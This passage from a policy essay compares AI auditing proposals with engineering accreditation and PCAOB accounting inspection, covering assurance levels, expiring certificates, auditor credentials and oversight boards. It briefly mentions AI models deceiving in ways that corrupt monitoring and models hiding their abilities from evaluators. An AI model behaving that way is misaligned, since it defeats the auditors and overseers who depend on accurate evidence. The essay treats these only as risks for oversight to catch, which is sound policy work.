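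ABET also paid for an evaluation. In *Engineering Change* (2006), Lattuca, Terenzini and Volkwein surveyed nearly 10,000 engineers who had graduated in 1994, before the reform, or in 2004, after it. The 2004 graduates rated their abilities at graduation higher. The differences were largest in areas such as teamwork, ethics and awareness of engineering's effects on society, and smallest in applying mathematics and science. So the schools seem to have added the new skills without weakening the old ones.

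This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Graduates rated themselves, and those from 1994 had to remember how capable they had been ten years earlier. Nearly every school came under the new criteria, so the researchers had no similar schools to compare them with, and employers were asking for better teamwork anyway. The study also gives little evidence about whether the graduates' bridges and machines were safer.

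An AI standard could apply the same idea to human oversight. It could require reviewers to catch at least 90% of serious errors planted in an agent's work, instead of requiring a person to approve the agent's decisions. A company could meet this with more reviewers, better software or a slower agent. If agents became too capable for people to check, the company would fail the test without anyone having to rewrite the requirement.

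The approach adds two problems. Results become harder to compare, because one company may plant obvious errors and another subtle ones. And a company that chooses its own measure gains a lot of discretion over whether it passes. Vague goals make this worse, as happened when the DNA laboratories met a standard that called for "sufficient" testing. ABET also had trouble with measurement, and replaced its eleven outcomes with seven in 2019, partly because schools found some of the originals hard to assess.

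### The frontier auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these ideas to the companies that build the most capable models. The lead author works at AVERI, which campaigns for such audits, and the paper's many contributors include people from METR and AIUC. Some of them would gain work if governments adopted the plan, though contributors do not necessarily agree with all of it.

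They want auditors to check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. The audits would cover the whole company, including the models it sells and those it uses only internally. Because audits differ in depth, they propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence readers should place in a finding.

| Level | Time | What auditors mainly rely on | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
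|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's own statements, plus standard tests | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months | Evidence they gather themselves | Problems in areas they didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Full access to models, records and staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
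| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and several independent teams | Tricks that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and, soon, the second level for the leading companies. In January, they thought the third level might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if investment began quickly. They describe the cost figures as loose estimates.

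The levels address a weakness in current credentials, where "audited" can describe three weeks of testing or a year of inspection. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, which the reviewers called relatively lightweight, would probably fall near the bottom of the scale, and a reader would see that on the label. But a single number doesn't show what the audit covered. Two companies could both advertise level 2 when one auditor had examined cyberattacks and the other biological weapons, so a buyer would still have to read the scope.

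The paper describes how its own plan could fail. If standards are too rigid, audits risk becoming "procedural box-ticking that misses actual risks". If standards are too flexible, companies will shop around for a lenient auditor and auditors will cut corners. The paper also predicts that companies will aim for whatever the auditor measures, whether or not it makes their models safer.

The paper proposes keeping the goals of an audit stable while letting the methods change. Auditors, not companies, would choose what to measure and what counts as failure. They could also record these choices before testing, so that nobody adjusts the pass mark after seeing the results. This moves discretion from the company to the auditor, which is an improvement only if the auditor is independent. The paper calls for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't leave them dependent on their clients,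 with progress by the end of 2026.

Giving auditors more freedom also makes audits less consistent. Two good auditors using different methods might reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and outsiders would struggle to tell an honest disagreement from a careless audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors agree when given the same evidence, though auditors can agree because they share a blind spot.

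### Findings that expire when the system changes

An accurate audit can become misleading within a few weeks of ending. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are an extreme example of what an unreviewed change can do. Davis and colleagues cite findings that Boeing had changed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and that pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors.

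Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changes materially, the finding would be downgraded until an auditor rechecks it. Different parts of the audit would run on different schedules. Auditors might study a company's management once or twice a year, review major releases as they happen, and use software to monitor the system's everyday behaviour continuously.

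For the insurer whose agent pays small claims, a certificate might lapse when the supplier replaces the underlying model, when the agent gains access to a new payment tool, or when the £500 limit rises. Changing the colour of the insurer's website would not affect the certificate. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a small update that makes the model slightly more accommodating to customers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

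Expiry prevents a certificate from outliving the system it describes, but it can be expensive. If a supplier updates its model every six weeks and each update requires a three-week audit, the system will be uncertified half the time. Eight audits a year would cost between $2.4 million and $4.8 million at the proposal's prices for the lowest level. A shorter set of repeat tests, like AIUC-1's quarterly ones, would be much cheaper but more likely to miss a new kind of fault.

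A strict rule would also give companies a reason to describe large changes as small ones, or to postpone a security fix, to keep their certificate. A company that buys its model from someone else may not know when the model has changed. Only about a quarter of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed discussed involving outside suppliers in the audit. An expiry rule would therefore have to make suppliers announce changes, or give auditors a way to detect them.

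### Tiers of auditors

The proposal includes a credential for individual auditors. Every accredited auditor would have basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity, information security or alignment. Organisations could earn accreditation based partly on how many credentialed staff they employ.

Dividing the credential this way addresses false certainty, because a client could see that an auditor knows about computer security but not about biological weapons. It also follows the National Academies committee's advice to use narrow specialties. A board could rewrite the alignment endorsement every few months without changing the basic exam.

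People without accreditation could still take part in audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. A researcher who has found a new way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities, for example, could contribute without taking an accreditation exam. The paper particularly recommends recruiting academics, who have many of the necessary skills and often have no financial tie to a developer.

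The drawbacks are more administration and a subtler pressure to conform. If firms need credentialed staff to win government contracts, the basic exam becomes nearly compulsory for anyone who wants to lead an audit, and the exam writers' ideas spread with it. The proposal would also protect auditors from some lawsuits if they follow "established best practices". Auditors need some protection, since a developer could sue over an honest but damaging report. But an auditor who tries a better method before it becomes established might lose that protection, so the rule should also cover new methods that the auditor has documented and justified.

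### Inspecting the auditors

Someone also has to check whether auditors do what their credentials imply. Brundage and colleagues use the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as their model. Congress created this nonprofit in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to set standards for the auditors of companies listed in the United States, inspect their work and punish violations. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The federal securities regulator must approve its standards.

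In 2023 the board's inspectors judged that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected. In 2024 the figure was 39%. Inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But these auditors were licensed and worked to detailed standards, which evidently wasn't enough to ensure that they gathered the evidence they needed.

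Better evidence that inspection improves audits comes from abroad. Some countries let the board inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States, and others refused. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that allow inspections may differ in other ways, but the result fits the Gujarat experiment, which used unannounced back-checks.

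Firms can cheat on inspections as well. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty after some of its senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and the firm revised its papers for some of them. The regulator also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training exams. An AI inspectorate would need to keep secret which audits it planned to inspect. It could learn more by having a second team repeat part of an audit, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, than by reading the first team's files.

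An oversight board costs money, gives auditors a reason to write defensively, and can come under the influence of the industry it inspects or of one government. To reduce these dangers, the proposal calls for several funding sources, many board members from outside both AI and auditing, and appointments involving more than one government. A board that answers to several funders and governments may find it hard to agree quickly.

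The PCAOB's own record is a warning that temporary standards can stay in place for a long time. In 2003 it adopted the accounting profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, and it took 21 years, until 2024, to replace the ones on auditors' basic responsibilities. Brundage and colleagues cite the replacement, AS 1000, as a good example of stating general principles, and the principles may well be good.

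An AI oversight board could avoid this by giving every requirement an end date. For example, a rule that auditors must check for annual red teaming might lapse after two years unless the board published its reasons for renewing it, including any evidence that the exercise finds faults. The board would then have to justify keeping an old rule, whereas now critics usually have to campaign to remove it. Companies would find it harder to plan, and the board might drop useful rules that nobody had studied. Naming an owner for each AI system takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but it may be a long time before anyone runs an experiment on it. For rules that are this easy to follow, the board could reasonably accept a good argument in place of experimental evidence.
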